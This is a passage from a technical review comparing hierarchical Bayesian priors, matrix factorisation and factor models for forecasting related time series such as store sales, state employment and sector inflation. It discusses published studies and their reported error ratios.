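For plain forecasting, the main alternatives are now pretrained forecasting models, which are neural networks trained on large collections of series and applied to new ones. Carriero and colleagues compare several methods on 123 monthly US series from 1999 to 2024, using only the data available at each date and leaving out forecasts for the first half of 2020. Their factor method is the regression of a series on its own past and common factors. Chronos-2 is a general pretrained model, and MACROCAST is their own smaller one for economic data. The table gives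 the median ratio of each method's RMSE to that of a one-lag autoregression.

| Months ahead | Factor model | Chronos-2 | MACROCAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.979 | 0.977 | 0.971 |
| 3 | 1.004 | 0.993 | 0.987 |
| 12 | 1.007 | 0.996 | 0.995 |

One month ahead, the factor model lowered the error by about 2%, almost as much as Chronos-2 did. From three months on, it no longer beat the simple autoregression. The pretrained models still beat it, but by less than 1.5%, so none of these methods forecasts a typical series much better than simply repeating its last value.

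Results vary much more between individual series than the medians show. For total employment one month ahead, which moves closely with the rest of the economy, the factor model cut the error by 13% and MACROCAST by 25%. For the federal funds rate, the interest rate that the US central bank steers, adding factors raised the error by 58%, while both pretrained models lowered it by about 13%. Carriero and colleagues adapt MACROCAST to economic data by training it on simulated panels, one in seven of which is generated by a dynamic factor model.

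Factor models do better when the data have a factor structure. Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence*, simulated a target series and 16 noisy companions that all followed one slowly changing factor. For a forecaster who knows exactly how the data were generated, using the companions reduces the lowest achievable mean absolute error from 0.775 to 0.736. A state-space model, a general form that includes dynamic factor models, reached 0.740 when fitted to 512 time steps. The pretrained models TimesFM-3 and Chronos-2 reached 0.759 and 0.773 from the same data. The simulation favours the fitted model, because its assumptions include the process that generated the series, but the result still shows that the pretrained models used only part of the information in those 512 steps.

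## What can each approach express that the other cannot?

A hierarchical regression and a factor model can both start from the same equation:

$$y_{i,t}=f_i'x_t+\varepsilon_{i,t}$$

In both models, sales at store $i$ in week $t$ equal the store's loadings $f_i$ times a vector $x_t$, plus noise. If $x_t$ contains known variables, such as the season, a trend or the chain's price, then $f_i$ contains the store's response to each of them. The model is a hierarchical regression if these responses have a common distribution that is estimated from the group of stores. If the forecaster has to learn $x_t$ from the sales, the model is a factor model.

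A learned $x_t$ can pick up events that nobody recorded, such as a heatwave that raised sales everywhere. But the forecaster then has to predict future values of $x_t$, whereas the dates of next year's seasons are already known. Errors in those predictions can build up over a long horizon. In *A Unified Framework for Long Range and Cold Start Forecasting*, Xie, Tank and colleagues (2017) forecast a full year of weekly flu rates for 311 regions. TRMF, which predicts its factors step by step, had a mean squared error of 1.15, compared with 0.58 for a plain average of each region's past years. But TRMF did better than the average on daily views of Wikipedia articles (0.33 against 0.38).

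The approaches also differ when similar events happen on different dates. Suppose ten stores each run one discount, all in different weeks, and each discount raises sales by about 30%. Chapados's model gives every store its own calendar of promotions, so it can treat the ten discounts as ten noisy measurements of similar effects. In the table of sales, no two discounts share a row or column, so a factorisation needs ten factors to reproduce them, and none of those factors helps to predict the next discount.

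### A penalty is a prior

Matrix factorisation already contains a simple prior on the loadings, in the form of its penalty on large values. Suppose the noise is normal with variance $\sigma^2$, and every loading comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$. For given factors, the most probable loadings of series $i$ minimise

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_t(y_{i,t}-f_i'x_t)^2+\frac{1}{\tau^2}\|f_i\|^2$$

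Multiplying by $\sigma^2$ gives the usual sum of squared errors plus a penalty $\lambda_f\|f_i\|^2$, where $\lambda_f=\sigma^2/\tau^2$. The same ratio had the effect of four extra weeks of data in the shrinkage formula for store averages.

Ordinary factorisation fixes the centre of this prior at zero, and the forecaster sets its spread by tuning $\lambda_f$. A hierarchical prior estimates both from the group. The difference matters most for short series. Suppose a store has four weeks of data with average sales of 20, the model has a single factor that equals 1 in each of those weeks, and $\lambda_f$ is 4. The penalty reduces the store's loading from 20 to 10. If the loadings of the other stores average 18, a prior with the same spread but centred at 18 gives a loading of 19.

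Salakhutdinov and Mnih (2008), in *Bayesian Probabilistic Matrix Factorization using Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, make exactly this change. Their loadings come from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_f$, and the model estimates both. For given factors, the average loading vector under the posterior is

$$\hat f_i=\Big(\Sigma_f^{-1}+\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_t x_tx_t'\Big)^{-1}\Big(\Sigma_f^{-1}\mu+\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_t x_t\,y_{i,t}\Big)$$

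where the sums run over the observed cells. This is the same weighted average of a series' own estimate and the group mean as in a hierarchical regression. The factors have a prior of the same kind, and Gibbs sampling draws the factors, the loadings and the parameters of both priors in turn. Salakhutdinov and Mnih advise against simply maximising over all of these at once. One way this can fail is the collapse to zero that Lindley and Smith ran into.

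They tested the model on about 100 million film ratings, from one to five stars, by 480,000 Netflix users. Users correspond to stores and films to weeks, so this tests how well the model fills in missing entries and does not directly test forecasting. The table gives the RMSE on ratings that Netflix withheld.

| Factors | Fixed penalty | Estimated prior | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.919 | 0.903 | 1.7% |
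| 60 | 0.919 | 0.899 | 2.1% |
| 150 | 0.921 | 0.897 | 2.7% |
| 300 | 0.927 | 0.895 | 3.4% |

With a fixed penalty, the error rose once the model had more than about 60 factors, but with an estimated prior it kept falling, even at 300 factors and about 150 million parameters. The gains were largest for users with few ratings, just as shrinkage helps short series most.

The Bayesian model also averages its predictions over many draws of the parameters, so some of the improvement may come from the averaging. Salakhutdinov and Mnih tried a simpler Bayesian version that kept the prior's centre at zero and estimated only its spread. It clearly beat the fixed penalty but did worse than the full model, which suggests that the more flexible prior itself helped.

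### Adding time to Bayesian factorisation

The Netflix model has no way to extend its factors into the future. Chen and Sun (2019), in *Bayesian Temporal Factorization for Multidimensional Time Series Prediction*, keep the estimated prior on the loadings and add a vector autoregression for the factors:

$$f_i\sim N(\mu,\Sigma_f),\qquad x_t=\sum_{l\in\mathcal L}A_l\,x_{t-l}+u_t$$

The model's first part is a hierarchical prior and its second part makes it a dynamic factor model, so it combines the two approaches. Unlike in TRMF, each factor can depend on the past values of all the other factors.

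Chen and Sun compared their full model with TRMF on traffic speeds in Guangzhou, Seattle and London and on passenger numbers in the Hangzhou metro. They made 48 comparisons, covering three forecast horizons and several patterns of missing data. They also built a Bayesian version of TRMF, in which each factor depends only on its own past. Measured by average percentage error, TRMF beat this version in 35 of the 48 comparisons. The full model beat TRMF in 35 and the Bayesian version in 47.

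Estimating the prior therefore did not improve accuracy by itself, and most of the gain came from letting the factors influence one another. Chen and Sun note that they had tuned TRMF's penalties extensively but ran the Bayesian version only once, with a vague prior, so the Bayesian version at least saves that tuning. The prior on the loadings could also add little with these data, because every model had ten factors and most series had hundreds or thousands of observations, enough to estimate ten loadings well without information from the other series' loadings.

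### Shocks that reach every store

In a hierarchical model like Chapados's, stores share information only through their parameters, and Chapados stresses that the series are independent given those parameters. The model therefore can't represent a correlation between two stores' sales in the same week, apart from the effects of explanatory variables. If stores A, B and C all sell far more than expected this week, next week's forecast for store D barely changes. In a factor model, next week's forecast rises for every store with a positive loading, provided the factor persists.

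Independence matters even more for totals. Suppose the forecast errors of 100 stores each have a variance of 1 and every pair has a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of the error in their total is

$$100+100\times99\times\rho$$

If the stores' errors are independent, the standard deviation of the error in the total is 10. With a correlation of only 0.1 between stores, the variance is 1,090 and the standard deviation is about 33. A forecaster who wrongly assumed independence would give a 95% interval of about 20 either side of the forecast, which would contain the actual total only 45% of the time. Checking the stores one by one would not reveal the mistake, because the interval for each store is correct.

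Even weaker correlation can account for most of the variance of a large total. *Hierarchies Everywhere* (Hollyman, Petropoulos and Tipping, 2022) repeats an example from a textbook by West and Harrison, in which demand for each of 1,000 products has a variance of 100. A common factor contributes 1 of that 100, so knowing the factor reduces the variance for a single product by 1%. In total demand, the product-specific parts mostly cancel out and contribute 99,000 to the variance, while the common factor contributes 1,000,000, or 91% of the variance.

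A hierarchical model produces some dependence between forecasts. A shared covariate, such as a national holiday, moves all the stores together, though the forecasts already allow for this if the date is known. Uncertainty about shared parameters also makes forecasts wrong in the same direction. If all 100 stores run a discount next week, and the estimate of its average effect has a standard error of 0.1 per store, this adds an error with a standard deviation of 10 to the total, raising its variance from 100 to 200. Unlike the error from a heatwave, this error shrinks as the chain gathers more data on discounts.

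A hierarchical prior does not require the errors of different series to be independent, so a forecaster can add correlations between them. For 100 stores there are 4,950 pairwise correlations, too many to estimate from short histories. A single common factor describes them with 100 loadings, one per store, and adding it gives a model that combines both approaches.

Common shocks can also push series in opposite directions. *Distributional Forecasting of EU Asylum Applications with Dynamic Multivariate Count Models* (Zens and Bijak, 2026) notes that a war may raise applications in many countries at once, while a restrictive policy in one country may divert applicants to others. Its model handles both cases with positive and negative loadings. If applications in two countries each have a forecast variance of 1 and a correlation of −0.5, their total has a variance of 1, half what it would be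 if they were independent.

In this model, the logarithm of a country's expected monthly count is its own random walk plus a weighted sum of common factors, which are also random walks. The volatility of both parts can change over time. Zens and Bijak made 100 successive forecasts for each of the 27 EU countries and compared 57 versions of the model. One month ahead, the best version for each country reduced a score for the whole forecast distribution by 10% on average, and the quantile loss at the 95% level by 25%, relative to a model with constant volatility and no factors.

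The larger gain for high quantiles makes sense because, when everything follows a random walk, the central forecast stays close to the latest level whether the last change was common or local, so the factors mainly affect the spread. But much of the gain may come from changing volatility. On these two scores, the best version had at least one common factor in 26 or 27 of the 27 countries. Picking versions at random would give about 26, because 54 of the 57 versions had factors. Zens and Bijak also chose the best versions using the same forecasts on which they report the gains, which makes the gains look larger than a forecaster could expect in practice.

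### Opposite seasons

Flu usually peaks in winter, which falls at opposite times of year in the two hemispheres. Suppose half of all regions are northern, with 10 more cases than their yearly average in January and 10 fewer in July, and the other half are southern, with the reverse. The average effect of each month across all regions is zero, so a hierarchical prior with a single mean for each month is centred on no seasonal pattern. A factor model needs only one factor, high in January and low in July, with a loading of 1 in the north and −1 in the south. Regions in both hemispheres then help to estimate the same pattern.

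Now add a northern region with a known yearly average but no record of its season. In January it reports 8 cases above that average, with a noise variance of 25. Its true July value is 10 below average. The methods give these July forecasts:

| Prior | Before the January report | After it |
|---|---|---|
| One mean per month, months unrelated | 0 | 0 |
| One factor, loadings centred at zero | 0 | −6.4 |
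| Two groups, membership unknown | 0 | −10.0 |
| Two groups, hemisphere known | −10 | −10 |

In the factor model, the January report implies a loading of 0.64, which also determines the July forecast. With two groups, the report makes it 99.8% likely that the region is in the north, so the forecast moves almost all the way to the northern value. Grouping works so well here because the regions within each hemisphere are identical.

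The method in the top row fails because its prior, like Chapados's, treats the effects of different months as unrelated. A prior that also estimated their covariance would capture that a high January goes with a low July, and would give the same −6.4 as the factor model. Nugteren and colleagues recommend a wider prior where related series may differ significantly. This would let the January estimate follow the region's own data more closely, but the July forecast would stay at zero.

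Subgroup priors are the more common answer. In *Model-based Clustering of Multiple Time Series*, Kaufmann and Frühwirth-Schnatter proposed estimating the groups and their parameters together, so that short series with similar dynamics can be pooled without pooling all the series. In their simulations, this improved both estimation and forecasting.

Clark and Huber simulate data from a factor model to test their clusters. They generate 80 series from four factors, and each series has a loading near 1 on one factor and near 0 on the other three. Clusters can therefore be a special case of a factor structure, in which the loadings bunch around a few points.

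Mixtures are less convenient when seasonal patterns vary continuously across series. A smooth yearly wave that peaks in any month is a weighted sum of two fixed waves, one peaking in January and one in April. Two factors can therefore represent every possible peak date, whereas a mixture needs a separate cluster for each date or must group neighbouring dates.

### A series with no history

A new store has no data from which matrix factorisation could estimate its loadings. A hierarchical model can still forecast the store's sales from the group means, with an interval wide enough to reflect the differences between stores. Chapados suggests using the model this way for new stores, although the stores in the experiment on sharing had at least four weeks of history.

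Ordinary factorisation forecasts zero for the new store because only the penalty acts on its loadings, and the penalty is equivalent to a prior with its centre fixed at zero. Bayesian factorisation avoids this problem by estimating the centre, $\mu$, from the group. With no observations, the formula for $\hat f_i$ reduces to $\mu$, so the new store gets the group's average loadings.

An average can still be useless, as it is for flu before the January report. Descriptive features, such as a store's size and region, can supply what is missing. Yu and colleagues outline a version of TRMF in which a store's loadings are a weighted sum of its features, so a new store gets loadings as soon as the forecaster has described it. But two stores with the same features then get the same loadings for ever, however different their sales turn out to be. Adding a deviation for each store solves this:

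$$f_i=Ba_i+u_i,\qquad u_i\sim N(0,\Sigma_u)$$

Here $a_i$ contains the features of store $i$, and $B$ converts them into loadings. This is a hierarchical prior whose centre depends on the features. For a new store, the best estimate of $u_i$ is zero, and it moves away from zero as sales data arrive. The same prior works in a hierarchical regression, where it can give coastal and inland stores different seasonal effects from the first day.

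Xie and colleagues test a model of nearly this form. They rearrange the data so that each column holds one year of one series. They then model the data as a seasonal pattern predicted from features, plus a factorisation of the remainder. The features are weighted word counts from Wikipedia's summary of the region or article. For flu, this summary may indicate the country, and therefore the hemisphere, before the model has any case data.

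For the test, they hid entire series and forecast a year of each from the features alone. They then revealed the first two months and forecast the other ten. The table gives mean squared errors, excluding extreme values for Wikipedia.

| | Flu, no data | Flu, two months | Wikipedia, no data | Wikipedia, two months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of series with similar features | 0.592 | 0.512 | 0.259 | 0.264 |
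| Features only | 0.511 | 0.467 | 0.238 | 0.230 |
| Features and factors | 0.521 | 0.452 | 0.237 | 0.223 |

When a new series has no data, the factors don't affect its forecast, and the last two rows differ slightly because the models learned their feature weights separately. After two months of data, the factors lowered the error by about 3% on both datasets. The series were standardised, so these errors measure how well the methods predicted the shape of the season. A retailer opening a new store would also have to predict its overall level of sales, which is often harder.

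## What does each approach add when one model contains both?

Müller and Watson put hierarchical priors and a common factor into the same model and measure what each adds in *Forecasting Related Time Series* (Journal of Applied Econometrics, June 2026). They start with a separate autoregression for each series and add six features one at a time, beginning with hierarchical priors and ending with a common factor. The results below come from their May 2025 slides, made while the paper was still in progress, so the published figures may differ.

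### From separate autoregressions to a common factor

In the starting model, each series varies around its own mean, and its deviation from that mean depends on the deviations of the previous 12 months:

$$y_{i,t}=\mu_i+u_{i,t},\qquad u_{i,t}=\sum_{l=1}^{12}\phi_{i,l}\,u_{i,t-l}+\sigma_i\,\varepsilon_{i,t}$$

The benchmark fits this equation to each series by least squares. The simplest Bayesian version also keeps the series separate, but gives every coefficient $\phi_{i,l}$ a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation $0.2/l$. Macroeconomists call this a Minnesota prior. It allows the coefficient on last month's value to be fairly large and pulls the coefficient on the value 12 months back almost to zero. Because the forecaster fixes the prior's mean and standard deviation in advance, no information passes between series.

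Müller and Watson then add these features:

1. Hierarchical priors replace the fixed ones, both for the coefficients on each lag and for the shock sizes $\sigma_i$.
2. Shocks follow a Student-t distribution, which allows occasional extreme months and so reduces their influence on the coefficients.
3. Additive outliers change one month's value without affecting later months, as a recording error would.
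4. The typical size of the shocks can rise and fall slowly over the years.
5. The mean and the autoregressive coefficients can drift, so recent data count for more.
6. A common factor $c_t$ moves all the series together, along with a common trend and common outliers.

The factor adds $\sum_{l=0}^{5}\lambda_{i,l}\,c_{t-l}$ to each series, so a state can respond to a national movement in the same month or up to five months later. The prior centres $\lambda_{i,0}$, the loading on the factor's current value, at 1 and the loadings on its past values at 0. A state with little data therefore starts out moving one for one with the rest of the country. The penalty in ordinary factorisation would instead pull its loading towards zero.

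The model treats the factor as one more series, whose autoregression coefficients come from the same hierarchical prior as those of the other series. The final step therefore doesn't show what a factor would add without the hierarchical priors.

Estimating the full model for 50 series and 400 months takes about 50 seconds. Müller and Watson use MCMC but change how the sampler updates the group's distribution. Suppose the states' coefficients on last month's growth average 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.10. A textbook sampler holds the 50 coefficients fixed while it draws a new group mean, so the mean typically moves by only about $0.10/\sqrt{50}=0.014$. Müller and Watson instead hold each state's distance from the mean fixed, measured in standard deviations. Raising the mean to 0.35 then raises every state's coefficient by 0.05, and the sampler accepts or rejects the change based on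 the data from all 50 states.

### Gains at different horizons

The table gives the RMSE relative to least squares for forecasts of average growth over the next one, three and six months. The model in each row includes the features of the models above it.

| Model | Employment, 50 US states | Industrial production, 16 European countries | Inflation, 17 US sectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed priors | 0.97 / 0.99 / 1.02 | 0.98 / 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.96 / 0.96 / 0.97 |
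| Hierarchical priors | 0.95 / 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.98 / 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.96 / 0.98 / 1.01 |
| Heavy tails | 0.94 / 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.97 / 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.94 / 0.97 / 1.01 |
| Additive outliers | 0.93 / 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.97 / 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.94 / 0.97 / 1.01 |
| Changing volatility | 0.93 / 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.97 / 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.96 / 1.00 / 1.02 |
| Drifting parameters | 0.93 / 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.97 / 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.95 / 0.95 / 0.96 |
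| Common factor | 0.90 / 0.90 / 0.95 | 0.95 / 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.95 / 0.96 / 0.96 |

For state employment, hierarchical priors helped most at long horizons, and the factor helped most at short ones. The priors lowered the ratio by 0.06 at six months but 0.02 at one month. The factor lowered it by 0.03 at one and three months and did not change it at six months.

A likely reason is that errors in persistence matter more over longer horizons. Under the fixed prior, the sum of the 12 coefficients has a standard deviation of only 0.25 around zero. If employment growth is strongly persistent, for example with coefficients that sum to 0.8, the fixed prior makes the forecasts return to the mean too soon. This adds little error one month ahead but more at six months, which fits the rise in the fixed prior's ratio from 0.97 to 1.02. The hierarchical prior can centre the coefficients on the persistence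 the states share. The factor instead supplies information about current national economic conditions, which becomes less useful as the horizon grows.

Small differences in the table deserve little weight. The employment forecasts start from each of the 235 months from December 1999 to June 2019, but those months contain only about 39 non-overlapping six-month periods. Employment also rises and falls together across states, so the 50 states provide far fewer than 50 independent tests. The 2007–2009 recession probably accounts for much of the squared error.

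For European industrial production, hierarchical priors made no difference at any horizon, while the factor lowered the error by about 2% at one and three months. Perhaps production growth has so little persistence that the group's coefficients are close to zero, where the fixed prior already puts them. The histories may also be long enough to estimate the coefficients without pooling. Either way, production can move together across countries even when pooling their parameters doesn't improve the forecasts.

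### Why hierarchical priors hurt the inflation forecasts

For US inflation, replacing fixed priors with hierarchical ones made no difference at one month but raised the ratio from 0.96 to 0.98 at three months and from 0.97 to 1.01 at six. Müller and Watson's slides don't explain this, but differences between sectors could. Energy prices often jump and fall back, while inflation in services such as rents tends to persist. If the group's typical coefficients imply persistence, the hierarchical prior makes a jump in energy prices look more lasting than it is, because zero is a better centre for a series without persistence. Clark and Huber warn that pooling series that differ strongly "ends up shrinking towards the wrong location".

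A small calculation shows why this harm could appear only at longer horizons. Suppose a sector's monthly inflation is pure noise around its mean, so all 12 true coefficients are zero, but the prior pulls each estimate up to 0.05. These errors raise the RMSE by only 1.5% for forecasts one month ahead. They raise it by 8% for forecasts of average inflation over six months, because all six monthly forecasts are wrong in the same direction while the noise partly averages out.

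The slides also report quantile losses, which suggest that hierarchical priors had a higher squared error than fixed priors because of a limited number of large misses. At the median, where quantile loss is half the absolute error, hierarchical priors had a slightly lower six-month loss than fixed priors, 1.00 against 1.02 relative to least squares. Squared error gives large misses more weight than absolute error does, so a few volatile sectors could produce this pattern.

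Changes in average inflation offer another explanation. Suppose inflation in a sector averages 4% in the first half of the record and 2% in the second, with independent monthly noise that has a standard deviation of 1 point. If a model assumes a constant mean of 3%, most values in the first half will be above that mean and most in the second half below it. The correlation between one month and the next will be about 0.5, even though the noise has no persistence. If average inflation fell in most sectors over the same decades, a hierarchical prior would pull each sector's estimate towards this false persistence, while a fixed prior at zero would reduce it.

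The later rows of the table are consistent with this account. Letting the means and coefficients drift lowered the six-month ratio for inflation from 1.02 to 0.96, the largest improvement from any step on that dataset. This made almost no difference for the other two datasets.

### One order out of many

That result also shows the weakness of adding features in a fixed order. If Müller and Watson had allowed for drift before introducing hierarchical priors, the priors might have looked harmless or even helpful for inflation. Six features, each present or absent, give 64 combinations, and the table covers seven of them.

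Measuring what hierarchical priors and the factor each contribute would require at least four models: one with neither, one with only hierarchical priors, one with only the factor, and one with both. The slides have no model with a factor and fixed priors. For employment at three months, the ratio falls from 0.99 with fixed priors to 0.94 with hierarchical priors and 0.90 in the full model. If a model with a factor and fixed priors had reached 0.91, adding hierarchical priors would lower the ratio by only 0.01, compared with 0.06 if it had reached 0.96.

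Such overlap is plausible because pooled coefficients can capture a persistent national cycle as persistence in each state's own growth, while a factor can capture the same cycle as one persistent movement that all the states follow.

### The edges of the forecast distribution

Allowing for heavy tails, outliers and changing volatility did little to reduce the average error, but allowing for changing volatility in particular helped forecasts of unusually high or low values. The table shows one-month-ahead quantile losses at the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, relative to least squares.

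| Model | Employment | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed priors | 1.00 / 0.98 / 0.99 | 1.01 / 0.99 / 1.00 |
| Hierarchical priors | 0.98 / 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.99 |
| Heavy tails | 0.97 / 0.95 / 0.96 | 1.05 / 0.99 / 1.06 |
| Additive outliers | 0.97 / 0.95 / 0.96 | 1.04 / 0.99 / 1.06 |
| Changing volatility | 0.96 / 0.95 / 0.93 | 0.90 / 0.99 / 0.88 |
| Drifting parameters | 0.95 / 0.94 / 0.93 | 0.86 / 0.97 / 0.88 |
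| Common factor | 0.91 / 0.92 / 0.92 | 0.83 / 0.96 / 0.85 |

Adding heavy tails alone made forecasts of inflation's outer quantiles worse. Large inflation shocks tend to cluster in turbulent periods, but a Student-t distribution with constant volatility gives an extreme month the same probability in calm years as in turbulent ones. Letting volatility change over time lowered the losses at the outer quantiles by 13% and 17% and did not change the loss at the median. RMSE got slightly worse, so a forecaster who looked only at RMSE would have dropped changing volatility from the model.

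The factor improved forecasts of the outer quantiles for all three datasets. For employment three months ahead, it lowered the loss at the 5% quantile from 0.89 to 0.83. That quantile is relevant to a state government that wants to know how bad a downturn could be.

Slides from September 2025, whose numbers are marked as preliminary, reach similar conclusions. Hierarchical priors and common factors help, while the other features help with quantiles but "not so much for point forecasts". Müller and Watson also compared the models of state employment using Bayes factors, which measure how much more probable the whole history is under one model than under another. Every feature was important by this measure. A model's Bayes factor improves when it describes the uncertainty more accurately, so a feature can raise it without changing the central forecast.

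### Sectors and the total

Müller and Watson also compared their full model with one from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, both for the 17 sectors and for total inflation. Headline inflation covers all sectors, and core inflation leaves out food and energy. These are RMSE ratios to least squares at one, three and six months:

| Forecast | Müller and Watson | New York Fed |
|---|---|---|
| Individual sectors | 0.95 / 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.95 / 1.03 / 1.15 |
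| Headline inflation | 0.94 / 0.92 / 0.87 | 1.00 / 0.99 / 1.01 |
| Core inflation | 0.90 / 0.78 / 0.69 | 0.93 / 0.83 / 0.76 |

In forecasts six months ahead, the full model lowered the error by 4% for individual sectors but by 31% for core inflation. Shared errors make up most of the error in a total, as in the example of the 1,000 products, so a modest improvement in forecasting the common movement can greatly improve the forecast of the total. The contrast was greater for the New York Fed model, which was 15% worse than least squares for individual sectors but 24% better for core inflation.

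The slides give totals only for the full model, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from the factor. Drifting means could account for much of it, because a slow decline in inflation across most sectors also produces a shared error in any model with constant means.

### A pattern estimated from total sales

A joint model of this kind is practical for 50 states but not for the many thousands of products in a supermarket. *Bayesian forecasting of multivariate time series* (2019), a review, describes one standard way to link individual series as a workhorse for "relatively low-dimensional series". In *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series*, Berry and West (2018) avoid the joint calculation by estimating a common pattern from total sales, where it is easiest to see, and using it in a separate model for each product.

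Each product's model has two parts, because many products sell nothing on a typical day. One part gives the probability that the store sells any units at all. The other gives the number sold on days with a sale, as one plus a Poisson count with mean $\mu_{i,t}$. Both parts have the same form, so it is enough to show the one for the Poisson mean:

$$\log\mu_{i,t}=a_{i,t}+b_{i,t}\log(\text{price}_{i,t})+\beta_{i,t}\,\phi_t$$

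Each product has its own level $a_{i,t}$, price effect $b_{i,t}$ and loading $\beta_{i,t}$, which can drift over time. All products share the day-of-week effect $\phi_t$, a latent factor in factor-model terms. Berry and West estimate it by fitting a time series model to the logarithm of total spaghetti sales in the store, rather than extracting it from the table of products. This separate model includes a trend, an average price, and weekly and yearly patterns.

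If total sales are 30% above normal on Saturdays, $\phi_t$ is about 0.26 on those days. A product with a loading of 1 then has a Poisson mean 30% above its normal level, and one with a loading of 0.5 has a mean 14% above it. With the shared pattern, each part of a product's model needs one seasonal coefficient to describe the week instead of six.

The calculation for each day has three steps:

1. The model for total sales produces a large number of random draws of future day-of-week effects, which reflect its uncertainty about them.
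2. Each product's model makes a forecast for every draw, and together these forecasts form the product's forecast distribution.
3. When the day's sales arrive, each product's model gives more weight to the draws that predicted them well and updates its own level, price effect and loading.

Once the draws are available, the product models do not affect one another, so a retailer can run them in parallel, and computation grows only in proportion to the number of products. The trade-off is that information flows only from the common pattern to the product models. If many products sell unusually well on Tuesdays, their models do not revise the common pattern directly, though the extra sales do enter the total. Each model also estimates its product's loading from that product's own sales, without a hierarchical prior that would pull it towards the loadings of similar products.

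### Four kinds of spaghetti

Berry and West tested the method on 17 spaghetti products in one US supermarket and report results for four of them. They fitted the models to 100 days of sales, then on each of the following 100 days forecast each of the next 14 days. The table shows how much the shared pattern reduced each error measure, averaged over the 14 horizons, compared with a model that estimates each product's weekly pattern separately. The last column uses a score that, like quantile loss, measures the quality of the whole forecast distribution.

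| Product | Mean daily sales | Days without a sale | Squared error | Absolute error | Whole distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 9.5 | 1% | 6% | 2.8% | 7% |
| D | 3.2 | 15% | 6% | 4% | 7% |
| E | 2.4 | 19% | 3% | 1.2% | 11% |
| F | 0.1 | 91% | 4% | 0% | 3% |

The shared pattern helped with all four products. Product C, a popular one, gained about as much as any other, although Berry and West had expected popular products to gain less because their own sales reveal the weekly pattern fairly clearly. Product F sells roughly 20 units in 200 days, or three for each day of the week. That is hardly enough to estimate a weekly pattern, but with so few sales, even a perfect pattern can't improve the forecasts much. Its absolute error did not change, because the median forecast was zero every day under both models.

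The evidence covers four products over 100 days in one store, which is thin for a method meant for thousands of products. Berry and West also ran each model with four settings for the amount of extra random variation and reported the best result for each product, horizon and measure. Both models benefited from choosing the setting afterwards, but a retailer would have to pick one in advance, and some of the smaller gains might then disappear.

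Berry and West expect products with short histories to gain most, but every product in this test had the same 100 days of training data. They also do not compare their pattern with one from factorising the product table. Total sales give the most weight to the best-selling products, so a pattern found only in slow sellers would barely affect $\phi_t$, but a factorisation of standardised series could detect it.

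### Neural networks with shared and separate parts

Neural networks can also supply the common factors. In Maddix, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Deep Factors with Gaussian Processes for Forecasting*, each series is a weighted sum of ten shared patterns plus a deviation of its own:

$$y_{i,t}=w_i'g_t+r_{i,t}+\varepsilon_{i,t}$$

A recurrent network produces the patterns $g_t$ from known inputs, and another network assigns the loadings $w_i$. The deviation $r_{i,t}$ follows a Gaussian process, a flexible model in which values close together in time tend to be similar. This process captures what is particular to the series and provides a measure of uncertainty. Training adjusts the shared networks and the Gaussian process settings together.

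Maddix and colleagues tested the deep factor model on short histories by training it on one week of hourly data, or 168 observations per series. They compared it with DeepAR and with Prophet, a tool from Facebook that fits a trend and seasonal patterns to each series separately. For the next 24 hours of electricity use, the normalised deviation was 0.103 for the deep factor model, 0.124 for Prophet and 0.132 for DeepAR. The gap was much larger on traffic, where the deep factor model scored 0.131, Prophet 0.380 and DeepAR 0.268. The deep factor model also had lower errors for forecasts of the next three days and at the 90% quantile.

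These results favour combining shared and separate parts over Prophet's purely separate models. But Maddix and colleagues did not remove either part of their model to see what it contributed. The deviations also lack the kind of hierarchical prior that Müller and Watson use, since each series has its own Gaussian process and information passes between series mainly through the ten patterns.

Amazon's researchers took the opposite route, using neural-network software to pool parameters without a common factor. In Bedard, Johnson and Sangrey, in *Cross-sectional State-Space Forecasting with Partial Pooling*, every US state has its own model of weekly applications to start a business, with a level, a trend, a short cycle, a yearly season and holiday effects. A penalty draws the states' parameters together. Leaving out the terms that allow some states to be more closely related than others, the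 fit maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(y_i\mid\theta_i)+\frac{N}{2}\log\det\Lambda-\frac{\lambda_1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\mathrm{Cov}(\theta)\,\Lambda\big)-\frac{\lambda_2P}{2}\,\|\Lambda\|_1$$

where each state has $P$ parameters and $\mathrm{Cov}(\theta)$ measures how far they spread around the average state. The matrix $\Lambda$ sets the strength of the pull for each parameter, and the fit estimates it along with everything else. This makes the penalty a hierarchical prior in all but name. Without the last term, the fit could move all the states to the same values and let $\Lambda$ grow without limit, which is the collapse that Lindley and Smith described. The last term makes a large $\Lambda$ costly and so prevents this.

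Bedard and colleagues leave out a joint distribution for the 51 series (the states and the District of Columbia) because they consider one effectively impossible to estimate when there are many series. The model still shares persistence, seasonal patterns and holiday effects across the series, but without a joint distribution, an unexpected value in one state does not change the forecast for another. A forecaster can model the dependence between a few series by treating them as one multivariate unit. The method also finds only the most probable parameters, so its intervals ignore uncertainty about the parameters.

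They report that the model was more accurate than DeepState, a neural network that also builds on state-space models, and more accurate than Prophet when the data were especially volatile. They attribute the advantage over Prophet to pooling, although the two models differ in other ways. Each forecast date took about ten hours on one machine, compared with 50 seconds for Müller and Watson's model, which was of similar size and also had a common factor.

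### Hierarchical priors against matrix factorisation

None of these studies compares a hierarchical regression with a matrix factorisation on the same series. Chapados compared joint fitting with separate fitting, and Yu and colleagues compared TRMF with local models and other factorisations. Chen and Sun added an estimated prior to a factorisation, but every version they compared was a factorisation. In September 2025, Müller and Watson still listed the "comparative performance of alternative models" as an open question. Any judgement about which approach would do better on a given retail or macroeconomic dataset therefore rests largely on inference from how the methods work.

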